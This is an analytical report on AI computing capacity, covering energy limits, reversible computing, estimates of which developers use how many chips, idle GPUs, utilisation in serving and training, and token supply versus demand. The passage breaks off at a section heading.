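Marius Hobbhahn and Besiroglu had earlier estimated the limit on speed per chip. They assumed that transistors cannot become smaller than about one silicon atom, and predicted in 2022 that GPU speeds would level off between 2027 and 2035 at 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion operations per second on 32-bit numbers. That is 1.5 to 15 times the H100's 67 trillion. The two estimates are compatible because chips can use less energy without getting faster, and buyers can install more of them.

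Suppose that AI eventually uses 500 gigawatts, about a seventh of the world's present electricity generation, and that chips reach 200 times the H100's efficiency. If cooling and other equipment improve in proportion, each H100-equivalent would need 1,500 / 200 = 7.5 watts, and the total would be

5 × 10^11 / 7.5 = 67 billion H100-equivalents

or about 1,300 times the stock at the end of 2026. Continuing the projection with flat spending reaches that level around 2050. With spending rising 30% a year it comes around 2039, but by then companies would have to spend about $30 trillion a year.

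### Reversible computing

Landauer's bound applies only to erasing information. In the 1970s his colleague Charles Bennett showed that a computer can in principle do any calculation without erasing anything, by keeping its intermediate results and then running the steps backwards to undo them. Such a reversible computer has no fixed minimum energy per operation.

Its circuits also have to recover the energy they use. An ordinary chip charges a wire suddenly and loses half of CV^2 as heat, where C is the wire's capacity for charge and V the voltage. If the voltage rises gradually over a time t, and R is the wire's resistance, the loss is about

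(RC / t) × CV^2

when t is much longer than RC. Running ten times more slowly therefore cuts the energy lost per operation by a factor of ten. Michael Frank, an engineer at Vaire Computing, a start-up that develops such chips, has estimated possible efficiency gains of up to 4,000-fold over conventional chips.

Reversible computing requires more hardware, because it takes ten chips running at a tenth of the speed to do the work of one at full speed. Over five years, an H100 with its share of cooling uses about 66,000 kilowatt-hours, which cost $4,600 at 7 cents each. Replacing it with ten slower chips at the same price each would save about $4,100 in electricity but cost an extra $225,000. Reversible computing would be worthwhile only if chips became far cheaper relative to electricity, or if their owners could not get more power at any reasonable price.

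## Finding out who uses the chips and how many sit idle

Money, electricity and factories limit how fast new chips arrive, but a developer can also expand by taking over existing chips. At the end of 2025, the five AI developers with the most computing power used roughly 38% of the AI chips in operation. Most of the remaining chips were already being used for other work. Estimates of the share of chips that were idle range from 7% to 95%, mainly because researchers count different things.

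### From electric power to chips

Who owns AI chips is a poor guide to who uses them. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, but they rent much of it out. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use.

OpenAI has disclosed the power capacity of its data centres, which reached 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how to turn this into chips. In simplified form, the calculation is:

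1. An H100 with its share of the server and network equipment needs 1,453 watts. A GB200, a Blackwell chip that counts as 2.53 H100-equivalents, needs 2,090.
2. OpenAI mostly rents Nvidia chips on long contracts, so its mix of chips should resemble Nvidia's past sales. That gives about 1.48 chips of the H100 generation for each Blackwell chip.
3. One megawatt therefore supports 10^6 × (1.48 + 2.53) / (1.48 × 1,453 + 2,090), or about 945 H100-equivalents.
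4. At 1,900 megawatts, the total is 1.8 million H100-equivalents.

Epoch AI's full model gives 1.74 million, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. The estimate would fall to just over a million if OpenAI's gigawatt figures included power for cooling and other building equipment, which Epoch AI considers unlikely.

OpenAI's reported cloud bill provides a check. It was $16.3 billion in 2025. At $2 an hour for each H100-equivalent, a price chosen here to show the method, that pays for

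16.3 × 10^9 / (2 × 8,760) = 930,000 H100-equivalents

This is an average over the year and is far too low as a year-end figure. If OpenAI's computing power grew at a constant percentage rate from 0.39 to 1.74 million during 2025, it averaged 0.90 million, which is consistent with the bill.

Anthropic has published no such power figures. Epoch AI relies on a memo in which OpenAI told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts, and a competitor's estimate may be biased. Data from individual sites partly support it. Amazon's Indiana campus, which serves Anthropic, had about 470,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and Anthropic also rents chips elsewhere. But Anthropic's reported cloud bill was only 42% of OpenAI's, while the memo's estimate of its power was 74% of OpenAI's. Cheaper chips and capacity that arrived late in the year could each explain part of the difference.

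For Google and Meta, the difficulty is dividing a known total. Google says about half of its AI computing goes to its cloud business, and outside analysts thought in mid-2025 that Meta split its chips about equally between advanced AI and recommendation systems. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for the end of 2025:

| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% confidence interval | Share of 16 million |
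|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 4% |

The last column gives shares of the 16 million H100-equivalents that were running if installation takes three months. If it takes six months, the five developers' combined share rises from 38% to 51%. Dividing by all 20 million sold gives 31%, which is too low because some of those chips were not yet installed. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had 10% to 15% and that the five together probably had under half. The newer data fit both estimates, though the second is doubtful if installation is slow.

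### What the other chips do

About 4 million of Google's H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025. If DeepMind used 1.6 million, the other 2.4 million served Google's own products and its cloud customers, including Anthropic. Meta uses large models to choose what people see on Facebook and Instagram, and credits them with much of a 30% rise in the time people spend watching Instagram videos. Smaller developers also need chips, as do companies that run freely available models or generate images and video. Epoch AI does not estimate how much computing power each of these uses.

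Alibaba has published the most detailed record of such work. *Heterogeneity at Hyperscale* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) covers six months of data from 155,410 chips shared by 81 Alibaba departments. Answering live requests made up 55% of the workload. About 70% of the chip hours spent on those requests went to older kinds of neural network, such as those that predict which product a shopper will click on. The data leave out the initial training of Alibaba's largest models, which usually takes place on separate clusters.

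The five leading developers could outbid some of these users, but the possible gain is limited. If they took over every running chip in the world, they would have 2.6 times as much computing power as they had at the end of 2025 (16 / 6.1). OpenAI's computing power has quadrupled each year, and at that rate it grows 2.6-fold in about eight months.

### How long the leaders can outgrow the rest

OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 18% of the running total at the end of 2025, and both have grown faster than the industry. Epoch AI illustrates where this leads with a 20% share. If the two companies' computing power grows fourfold each year and the world's grows threefold, their share after t years is

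20% × (4/3)^t

The share doubles in ln 2 / ln(4/3) = 2.4 years, which Epoch AI rounds to 2.5, and reaches 84% after five years. Dividing 100% by the 33% difference in growth ignores compounding and gives three years.

The result depends on how fast the world's total stock grows. If it grows 2.6-fold a year, as projected for 2026, the share doubles in 1.6 years. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about the arrival of advanced AI, also predicted that use would become concentrated in the leading companies.

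Once the leaders use most of the world's chips, their computing power can grow only as fast as the total. To keep quadrupling it every year, with price-performance improving 1.3-fold a year, the industry would have to multiply its spending by about 4 / 1.3 = 3.1 each year. Starting from $1 trillion, annual spending would reach almost $10 trillion two years later.

### The claim that 95% of capacity is unused

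Cast AI reported in 2026 that GPUs in business clusters had an average utilisation of 5%, a widely quoted figure which suggests that companies have plenty of unused computing power in their own clusters. The company sells software that cuts cloud server costs, so it benefits when customers believe they waste a lot. It measured clusters that run Kubernetes, a program for managing software across many servers, on the clouds of Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The sample contained 23,000 clusters, according to Knowles (2026), in *Cast AI report finds 5% GPU use in Kubernetes clusters*.

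The sample is large but not representative. Cast AI took its measurements before the clusters' owners switched on its cost-cutting features, and organisations that look for such a service probably waste more than most. Leading AI developers are probably rare in the sample, because they usually rent bare machines on four- or five-year contracts and manage much of the software themselves, as SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes. If the average gives every cluster equal weight, thousands of small, neglected clusters could outweigh a few large, busy ones. One organisation in the sample ran 136 Nvidia H200 chips at 49% utilisation.

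Every chip could be doing a little work when average utilisation is 5%, so the figure does not show that 95% of the chips are idle. Elsewhere in its report, Cast AI gives a utilisation of 200% to 300% for a cluster where several programs share each chip, so "utilisation" there must mean something other than how active the chips are.

TechRadar's *Why 95% of enterprise GPUs sit idle* uses the figure as evidence that the largest AI companies hoard chips they barely use, but Cast AI's data don't support that claim. The article's author works for io.net, a network that rents out spare chips.

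Low utilisation is also normal for ordinary servers. In the same clusters, general-purpose processors averaged 8% utilisation and memory 20%. Personal computers are also idle much of the time. One used for 40 hours a week is unused for the other 128, or 76% of the time, and is often idle during the 40 hours too. Slow network connections and limited memory make this spare time hard to use for AI.

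### What other records show

Researchers have published measurements from several clusters whose owners were not selling anything. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (Sheinberg, Gupta and Li, 2026) covers 319 chips at Princeton University, monitored ten times a second for ten days in autumn 2024. *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (Lei, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) covers 756 chips at another academic cluster over a month in early 2026. The table compares their results with those from Alibaba and Cast AI.

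| Chips | What counts as use | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, all jobs | A job has reserved the chip | 93% |
| Alibaba, high-priority jobs only | A job has reserved the chip | 68% |
| Academic cluster, jobs of two hours or more | The chip shows visible activity | 61% |
| Princeton | Share of arithmetic blocks active, on average | 29% |
| Alibaba, live requests | Share of arithmetic blocks active, median | 6% |
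| Cast AI's sample | "Utilisation" | 5% |

The estimates differ mostly because they define utilisation differently. An A100 has 108 blocks of arithmetic units. If a program uses one of them without pause, Nvidia's standard monitoring tool can report 100% utilisation, while the measure used at Princeton gives about 1%. Data from Alibaba's cluster alone could support a report that 7% of chips are idle, because no job has reserved them, or that a typical live service leaves 94% of capacity idle. Only the unreserved chips are free for another job to simply start on them.

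Measures of use also depend on what is counted. At Princeton, half of all jobs kept less than 5% of the arithmetic blocks active on average, yet the cluster as a whole averaged 29%. *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters* (Zhang and Liao, 2026) found that 52.7% of the job records in Alibaba's data never reached the point where the program was ready to run. This is a share of attempts, not of chip time, and a failed start may hold a chip for much less time than a successful training job. The same paper cites a review that puts typical utilisation in the clusters of Alibaba, Microsoft and other large operators at 25% to 50%.

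Some groups of chips are almost unused. *NotebookOS* (2025) reports that chips reserved for notebooks (interactive sessions in which researchers write and test code) were idle more than 81% of the time. *ModelLess* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined about 4,000 chips that the Chinese payments company Ant Group had assigned to rarely used services, and found that about 3,000 received no real requests during the two weeks studied. The company kept those services ready for later tests or in case it had to return to an older version. The study selected services for their low traffic, so the three-quarters share does not apply to all of Ant Group's chips.

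### Why chips stand idle during a shortage

Services that answer people directly need enough chips for their busiest moments. *ROSE* (2026) replayed a day of real requests on eight chips and found that their arithmetic blocks were only 18.9% active on average. Operators can remove chips from a service when demand falls, but they keep some spare. *MOLT* (2026) reports that one platform targets 60% utilisation by default. At Alibaba, the idle capacity that departments hold in reserve peaks around midnight.

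Lending these chips out is difficult because loading a large model can take minutes. Shi and colleagues studied 1,100 Ant Group chips that did receive requests, and calculated that the company could lend up to 46% of chip time without breaking its promises about response times if the original service could return in 5 seconds. With a return time of 4 minutes, the share fell to 8%. When a service gave up its chips after a minute without requests, half of the idle periods lasted about another minute or less, but periods longer than an hour made up 59% of the idle time. A borrower could therefore get useful work done, but would face about 99 interruptions per chip each day.

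Idle chips may also be unusable because of where they are. Li and colleagues found enough free A100s at Alibaba for eight jobs of 128 chips each, but none of those jobs could start if all its chips had to be connected to the same network switch, as users often request to speed up communication. In other cases, the ordinary processors in the same server as the free chips were already taken. Depending on the job, between 5% and 28% of idle chips were unusable for reasons like these.

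Users make shortages worse by keeping chips they do not need. Cast AI notes that companies hesitate to release capacity they may not get back. At Princeton, jobs that needed several chips waited a median of two days, although the cluster averaged 29% utilisation. About 80% of users' estimates of a job's running time were wrong by more than a factor of two, which made the queue hard to plan.

Operators have already recovered some of the waste, which leaves less for better AI software to recover. Alibaba raised the share of its chips that were reserved from 68% to 93%, a 1.37-fold gain, by selling unreserved capacity at a discount for jobs it can interrupt. Tom's Hardware reports that Alibaba also cut the number of chips needed for several dozen language models from 1,192 to 213 by letting models share chips. The second gain is much larger, but it applies to a small group of models, while the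 first covers the whole cluster.

### Rents as a sign of scarcity

Rental prices show how hard it is to get a chip. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, reports that the hourly price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose 38%, from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. The firm helps arrange such rentals, so it is not neutral, but Epoch AI also reports that prices rose about 30% in 2026. An old chip should become cheaper to rent as better ones arrive, and a B200 costs 40% less than an H100 for the same rated computing power. The H100's rising rental price is therefore strong evidence of a shortage. Some of the shortage came from reduced supply, because expensive memory led some operators to delay new clusters.

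Prices posted online show the same pressure on newer chips but not on the oldest. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) reports median hourly prices from October 2024 to November 2026. They rose from $2.12 to $5.45 for the newest group and from $1.35 to $1.60 for chips of the H100's era, but fell from $1.77 to $1.06 for older chips. The mix of chips and sellers changes from month to month, so better chips may account for part of the increase in the newest group.

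Rents can be high even when some chips sit idle, because they reflect what customers will pay for the chips offered for rent, and a company that holds an idle chip on a long contract keeps it off the market. At $2.35 an hour, leaving an H100 idle for a year costs $20,600. A company may accept that cost if it expects to need the chip later and doubts it could find another.

### The lease of Colossus 1

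In May 2026 Anthropic, which had too few chips at the time, agreed to rent the whole of Colossus 1, the Tennessee data centre that xAI had built for its Grok models. In late March some heavy users of Anthropic's Claude had reached their five-hour usage limits in 20 minutes, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?*. In the same article, the researcher Lennart Heim explains that developers cannot forecast demand accurately and that building too much leaves them with expensive chips they cannot use.

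xAI seems to have had that problem. An analyst quoted in Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) said that Grok never attracted enough users to fill Colossus 1. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* gives another reason. The site combines different types of chip, which made it unsuitable for training Grok but still usable for running finished models. Both explanations could be true, and in either case chips of little use to one developer were valuable to another. The site's roughly 300,000 H100-equivalents equalled a quarter of what Anthropic had used at the end of 2025.

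Willison (2026) quotes the terms from SpaceX's stock market filing. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, after a cheaper start, and either side can end the agreement with 90 days' notice. If the payment covered Colossus 1 alone, the price would be

15 × 10^9 / (300,000 × 8,760) = $5.71 per H100-equivalent per hour

or more than twice the March rent for an H100. The agreement also includes part of Colossus 2, so the true price is lower. At $2.35 an hour, the same money would rent about 730,000 H100-equivalents. Unless Anthropic gets another 430,000 from Colossus 2, it is paying more than that rate, and Epoch AI thinks the premium may be large.

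Axios also repeats a report that Musk's company was using only 11% of its chips' potential, but that figure could reflect chips running below capacity as well as chips sitting idle.

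## Calculating how much of its rated capacity a busy chip delivers

Chips that run all day still deliver much less than their rated speed. They reached about 35% to 55% of that speed in the best-documented large training runs, and might reach about 60% in a busy service that answers users. Running at full rated speed would multiply the output of busy chips by roughly 1.7 to 4, the same gain as 7 to 17 months of growth in the world's stock of chips.

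### Why a chip waits for data

A chip has to move a model's parameters from memory to its arithmetic units before it can use them. An H100 can fetch 3.35 trillion bytes a second and perform up to 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it could do about 590 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte. When a model writes a token for a single user, each one-byte parameter takes part in only two operations, a multiplication and an addition. The arithmetic units are then busy for

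2 / 590 = 0.3% of the time

Operators avoid most of this waste by serving many users at once. The chip fetches a parameter once and uses it for every user in the group, or batch. With about 295 users, the arithmetic takes as long as the fetching. Large batches use the chip well but make each user wait longer, a tradeoff that Tom's Hardware's *InferenceMax AI benchmark tests software stacks, efficiency, and TCO* sums up as "fast, big, or cheap — pick two".

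The imbalance grows with every generation of chips. At the rates Del Sozzo and Fleming found for Nvidia's data-centre chips, the number of operations a chip can do in the time it takes to fetch one byte doubles about every 2.5 years.

To estimate how long a step takes, engineers calculate the time for the arithmetic and the time for moving data, and use the longer of the two:

time = max(computing time, data-moving time)

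This works because a chip can fetch the data for its next calculation while it does the current one. If the chip cannot overlap fetching and calculating at all, the true time is the sum of the two times, which is at most twice the estimate.

### Reading a prompt and writing an answer

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) applies the rule to Kimi K2.6, a trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that uses 32 billion of its parameters for each token. The hardware is a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips connected by fast links. Together, the chips can do 7.2 × 10^17 four-bit operations and move 5.76 × 10^14 bytes each second. Each of B simultaneous users sends a prompt of 8,000 tokens and receives an answer of 1,000.

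The model first reads the whole prompt in parallel, a stage called prefill. At two operations per active parameter per token, one user's prompt takes

8,000 × 2 × 3.2 × 10^10 / (7.2 × 10^17) = 0.0007 seconds

or 0.7 milliseconds. The model also has to relate each token to the earlier ones, a process called attention, which brings the computing time to about 1 millisecond per user. Its parameters take up half a byte each, or 500 gigabytes in total, and the rack can fetch all of them in 0.87 milliseconds for the whole batch. With 100 users, prefill therefore needs 100 milliseconds of arithmetic and less than 1 millisecond of data movement, so arithmetic sets the pace.

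Prefill leaves about 280 megabytes of intermediate results for each user. The rack stores these in the KV cache (short for keys and values) so that the model does not have to reprocess the prompt for every word of the answer.

The model then writes the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the one before. For every token, the rack has to fetch the parameters again, along with every user's cache. Over 1,000 tokens, this takes

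1,000 × (500 GB + 0.28 GB × B) / 576 TB per second ≈ 868 + 0.5B milliseconds

The arithmetic takes at most 0.5B milliseconds for B users. (Epoch AI gives both 0.3B and 0.5B, but uses 0.5B in its later results.) With 100 users, the rack spends 918 milliseconds fetching data and no more than 50 calculating, so memory bandwidth limits its speed. Kimi's design adds to the imbalance because each token needs only 3% of the parameters, but different tokens need different ones. A large batch therefore requires the rack to fetch nearly all of them.

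### Overlapping the two stages

While the rack reads prompts, its memory links are mostly idle, and while it writes answers, its arithmetic units are. Operators therefore cut new prompts into pieces and process them while the rack writes answers for earlier users, a technique called chunked prefill. One round of answers then takes

max(1.5B, 869 + 0.5B) milliseconds

where 1.5B is all the arithmetic and the other term is all the data movement. The two are equal at about 870 users. At that point a round takes 1.3 seconds, compared with 2.2 seconds if the rack did the stages one after the other, so overlapping raises output by two-thirds.

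| Users at once | Time for one round | Tokens per second, whole rack | Tokens per second, each user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.92 seconds | 109,000 | 1,090 |
| 400 | 1.07 seconds | 374,000 | 940 |
| 870 | 1.31 seconds | 667,000 | 770 |
| 2,000 | 3.00 seconds | 667,000 | 330 |

With fewer than 870 users, adding more raises the rack's output and slows the others only slightly. Above 870, the arithmetic units are always busy, so extra users only slow the service. Longer prompts lower this threshold, because the computing time for attention grows with the square of the prompt's length. With 25,000-token prompts, the threshold is 130 users.

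Another technique, speculative decoding, produces several tokens each time the rack fetches the parameters. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them in one pass, keeping those that match what it would have produced. According to Epoch AI, good versions roughly triple generation speed for a given batch and raise total output 1.6 to 2 times.

Drafting helps only while fetching data is the bottleneck. If the rack writes three tokens for each fetch, the crossover in the formulas above falls from 870 users to about 220, but the maximum stays at 667,000 tokens a second. Drafting is therefore most useful to services with few users or strict speed requirements.

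### What real machines deliver

These formulas assume that every part of the rack runs at its rated speed. To correct them, Epoch AI used 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same basic design as K2.6. The tests come from InferenceX, a public benchmark that SemiAnalysis runs. Epoch AI predicted how long each run would take to produce its first token and each later one, then looked for the three corrections that best fitted the measurements:

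- The arithmetic units reach 65% of their rated speed.
- Memory reaches 30% of its rated bandwidth.
- Each step takes an extra 5 milliseconds, for communication between chips, scheduling and similar delays.

The 30% probably understates how well the memory itself works. The formulas have no separate term for the time spent moving data between chips, so the memory correction includes that time too.

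With these corrections, Epoch AI's estimate for the rack falls from about 640,000 tokens a second to 400,000. (The 640,000 comes from a slightly more detailed calculation than the one above.) Almost all of the fall comes from arithmetic running at 65% efficiency, which raises the time each user needs from 1.5 milliseconds to 1.5 / 0.65 = 2.3 milliseconds and limits the rack to about 430,000 tokens a second. Fixed delays account for most of the rest.

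Poor memory efficiency hardly lowers this maximum, but it raises the number of users the rack needs to reach it. Without drafting, the crossover rises from 870 to about 4,500 users. A service with a few hundred users per rack would fall far short of 400,000.

The estimate for a full rack is also an extrapolation, because the highest-output Kimi tests used much smaller systems. Across all test runs, the uncorrected formulas predicted five times the measured speed on average, although the error was smaller for high-output runs. A typical real system may therefore deliver closer to 20% than 60% of its theoretical speed.

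Part of this gap arises because serving each user faster reduces a system's total output. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) gives results from the industry benchmark group MLCommons for Vera Rubin NVL72, Nvidia's newer 72-chip system. With 1,536 requests at once, the system produced 48,929 tokens a second, but each user received only 32 a second, and one request in ten waited more than nine seconds for its first token. With five requests at once, each user received 161 tokens a second, and nine requests in ten waited no more than 0.2 seconds for their first token, but the system produced only 804 tokens a second, less than 2% of its total with 1,536 requests.

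Some engineers prefer to measure goodput, the number of requests per second that meet every promised response time. As an operator admits more requests, total output can keep rising after goodput has started to fall.

### How many tokens the world could produce

Nvidia had sold about 27,000 racks of GB200 chips and 21,000 racks of the newer GB300 chips by the end of 2025. At 400,000 tokens a second each, the GB200 racks alone could generate 10.8 billion tokens a second. Epoch AI estimates the total for both kinds of rack when each user receives at least 35 tokens a second. The last column adds the prompts that the racks would process in the same time.

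| Prompt and answer, in tokens | Tokens written per second | Tokens read and written per second |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 and 1,000 | 20 billion | 180 billion |
| 25,000 and 1,000 | 6 billion | 156 billion |
| 128,000 and 1,000 | 500 million | 65 billion |

The number of tokens written falls 40-fold from the shortest prompts to the longest, but the total processed, including prompts, falls less than threefold. People often compare a count of written tokens with one that includes prompts, and this mistake alone produces a 26-fold error when prompts are 25,000 tokens long.

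These racks had about 40% of the world's rated AI computing power. Dividing the estimate by 0.4 would overstate the world total, because older chips produce far fewer tokens for the same rating. The estimate itself is also somewhat high for the end of 2025, since it includes racks that customers had bought but not yet switched on.

### Whether demand is outgrowing supply

Google has reported processing 1.2 billion tokens a second across its products. The newsletter Exponential View puts the total for all providers at 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or about 5 billion a second. If that total includes prompts, as Google's figure probably does, it is 3% to 8% of what the Blackwell racks could process.

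The estimate of capacity is for a fairly small model under good conditions, so this large surplus may not conflict with the rising rents and usage limits of 2026. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cost 7.5 times as much per token as Kimi K2.6 and was probably much larger. If, to use invented numbers, the average model needs five times as much computation as Kimi and real services reach half the corrected speed, the 3% becomes 30%. Companies also need chips for training and experiments, and spare capacity for busy hours.

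Epoch AI also estimated how much software engineers could use. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, which is about a million written tokens per person per day if prompts are 25 times as long as answers. Some Apple engineers may spend up to $300 a day on tokens, enough for 25 million written tokens from Kimi K2.6. The world has around 30 million software engineers, and 47% of developers in a 2025 survey used AI daily. If 14 million engineers used AI this heavily, they would need

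14 × 10^6 × 10^6 / 86,400 = 160 million tokens a second at Meta's rate

14 × 10^6 × 25 × 10^6 / 86,400 = 4 billion tokens a second at Apple's limit

The higher number is a poor guide to actual demand because it is calculated as if everyone would use the most that Apple allows and engineers everywhere had employers willing to pay as much.

The growth rates are stronger evidence of a shortage. The number of tokens processed, at Google and across all providers, has grown about tenfold a year. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the capacity to serve a fixed model grows by a factor of 3.4 a year, in line with growth in computing power (memory bandwidth grows by a factor of 4.1). At these rates, the ratio of demand to supply rises by a factor of about 2.9 (10 / 3.4) each year.

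With 25,000-token prompts, capacity at the end of 2025 was 1.5 times the higher estimate of engineers' demand, a surplus that would disappear in under five months. It was nearly 40 times the lower estimate, a surplus that would last more than three years. The higher estimate, with its early shortage, fits better with events in 2026, when H100 rents rose and Anthropic limited use at busy times.

Tenfold growth in tokens is still weak evidence of tenfold growth in demand for large models. Some of the added tokens came from small, cheap models that did not exist a year earlier, and many users would have used less if prices had stayed the same. Use also cannot grow faster than supply for long. Once providers run out of spare chips, rising demand leads to higher prices, usage limits and a shift to smaller models.

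### Utilisation in large training runs

Training reads large amounts of text in parallel, so it resembles prefill more than writing, and memory bandwidth limits it less. Developers measure its efficiency by model FLOP utilisation, the share of peak speed that goes into the operations the model needs:

utilisation = 6ND / (chips × seconds × peak speed per chip)

The most detailed public record of a very large run comes from Meta, which trained the biggest Llama 3 model in 2024. The model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, which required 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Meta reported 30.84 million hours of H100 time, or 1.11 × 10^11 chip-seconds. Each chip therefore averaged 340 trillion operations per second, or 35% of the H100's peak of 989 trillion on 16-bit numbers. While training was under way, Meta measured 38% to 43% of peak. Interruptions explain some of the difference,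 and the reported hours may include other work on the model.

Utilisation roughly doubled in the early 2020s and has risen little since. Google's researchers estimated 21% for OpenAI's 2020 model, GPT-3, and reported 46% for their own 2022 model, PaLM. ByteDance reached 55% in 2024 on 12,288 chips of an older, less powerful type than Meta's. Leading developers now publish few such figures, so their current utilisation is uncertain. If the 11% that Axios repeated for Musk's company measures the same thing, its utilisation was about a quarter of Meta's.

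The losses have several causes:

- **Communication.** Chips have to combine their results after every step. When Meta went from 8,192 chips to 16,384, utilisation fell from 43% to 41%.
- **Waiting in line.** A large model is often split into consecutive parts on different chips. At the start of a step the last chips have nothing to work on, and at the end the first chips have finished. With p parts and m small batches per step, a simple schedule leaves chips idle for (p − 1) / (m + p − 1) of the time. That is 19% for 16 parts and 64 batches, though better schedules reduce it.
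- **Small operations.** Some steps between the large multiplications do little arithmetic for each byte they fetch.
- **Repeated work.** To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results and calculate them again later. The formula does not count the repeated operations as useful.
- **Failures.** Meta's run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or one every three hours, mostly because of hardware faults. Meta still kept the run going more than 90% of the time.

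Failures interrupt runs more often as the number of chips grows. At the same failure rate per chip, a run on 160,000 chips would stop about every 19 minutes. Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* lists reliability, memory bandwidth and networking among the things buyers should compare, and notes that a model designed for one type of chip may perform poorly on another.

The choice of peak speed can change the result by a factor of two or more. In 2024, DeepSeek trained its V3 model, which has 37 billion active parameters, on 14.8 trillion tokens. This took 2.66 million chip-hours on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links. Each chip therefore averaged 343 trillion operations a second, which is 35% of its 16-bit peak but 17% of its 8-bit peak. DeepSeek did most of the arithmetic in 8 bits. Nvidia also advertises speeds twice as high for calculations in which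 half of the numbers are zero, and dividing by those speeds gives half the true utilisation.

Since these runs, training has also come to include tasks with checkable answers, for which a model must generate many attempts. Generating text makes poor use of a chip's arithmetic units, so the share of peak speed that training reaches may be falling even as developers get better at each part of the work.

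### Why capacity for agents grew faster than rated capacity

AI agents, which carry out long tasks such as programming, depend on memory more than ordinary chat does. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that agents now dominate the traffic of commercial AI services. An agent keeps returning to the same conversation, so 95% or more of each prompt can already be in the cache. Tests that use a fresh 8,000-token prompt each time, like Epoch AI's example, therefore measure agent work poorly. If an agent's prompt has 128,000 tokens and 95% of them are in the cache, the rack processes only 6,400 new tokens but must still store and fetch the whole cache.

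For Kimi K2.6, such a cache takes up about 4.5 gigabytes. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory. After loading the 500 gigabytes of parameters, it has room for about 31 conversations, or 4 per chip. A rack of 72 GB300s has 20.7 terabytes, enough for about 4,500 conversations, or 62 per chip. The newer chip can therefore hold 16 times as many, although its 8-bit speed is only 2.5 times as high.

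This helps to explain why Li found that capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year when measured by agent work, but only 2.6-fold when measured by rated computing power. Nexithon Technologies reports that, by Li's index, one GB300 in a 72-chip rack does about 25 times as much agent work as an H100. Nearly identical chips in eight-chip servers do about half as much as those in the rack.

Most of the 1.8 ratio between the two rates probably reflects purchases of chips with more memory and better links, which software could not have added to an H100. The ratio does not mean that operators recovered wasted capacity on their existing chips. If supply for agents keeps growing 4.6-fold a year while demand grows tenfold, demand will outgrow supply by a factor of 2.2 a year instead of 2.9.

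Better software has also raised output on unchanged hardware. TechBriefly's *Nvidia reports 50x throughput gain for Blackwell Ultra in agentic AI push* (2026) cites SemiAnalysis tests in which output per chip doubled at some service speeds within about four months. According to Nutanix's *Measuring AI Performance Shifts to API*, GB300 systems produced 2.77 times as much per chip on a reasoning test as they had six months earlier, almost entirely because of software. New chips apparently start well below their potential, and engineers close much of the gap within months.

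Storing more context can help too. The storage company WEKA and the cloud provider Nebius ran 512 programming sessions at once on a server with eight B300 chips. When they added a shared store of flash memory for old caches, the server generated 3.7 times as many tokens per hour. Without that store, 60% of prompt processing repeated earlier work. Eliminating the repetition could speed up the server at most 2.5-fold, so the rest of the gain must come from something else, perhaps less congestion. WEKA sells this kind of storage, so it had a reason to choose a demanding test.

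### How much perfect utilisation would add

The possible gain is the inverse of the share of theoretical speed that chips reach now.

| Work | Share of theoretical speed | Gain from perfect utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | 35% to 55% | 1.8 to 2.9 times |
| Busy service on a full rack | About 60% | 1.6 times |
| Average Kimi test run | About 20% | 5 times |

If half of all busy chips train models and half serve users, the overall gain is between 1.7 and 4 times. It is 1.7 times if every service already runs as well as Epoch AI's corrected rack, and 4 times if services run no better than the average test run. At the 2.6-fold annual growth projected for 2026, the world's stock of chips would grow by the same factors in 7 to 17 months.

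Developers could not achieve all of this gain, because even large multiplications rarely reach a chip's rated speed. If 65% of rated speed is a practical maximum, Meta's training run could have been only 1.5 to 1.9 times as fast. Services could gain more by using larger batches, but this would slow answers for users who pay for quick ones.

Two other kinds of improvement can exceed these limits. The first is using shorter number formats, which raises the peak speed. Training in 16 bits at 40% of the 16-bit peak uses only 20% of the 8-bit rating used to count H100-equivalents, so switching entirely to 8 bits could at best double the speed again. The second is reducing the number of calculations needed, by storing context or using better algorithms.

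## Testing new programs on old computers

A chip running at its full rated speed may still do far more calculation than the task requires. Researchers have measured this kind of waste outside modern AI by running new programs on old computers. In chess, better software did the work of hardware 100 to 1,000 times as powerful. On a standard type of logic problem, 20 years of better software helped about as much as 20 years of better hardware. Programmers also made one common calculation more than 50,000 times as fast on a single machine, but they didn't reduce the amount of arithmetic, and AI developers already use most of the same techniques.

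### How the comparison works

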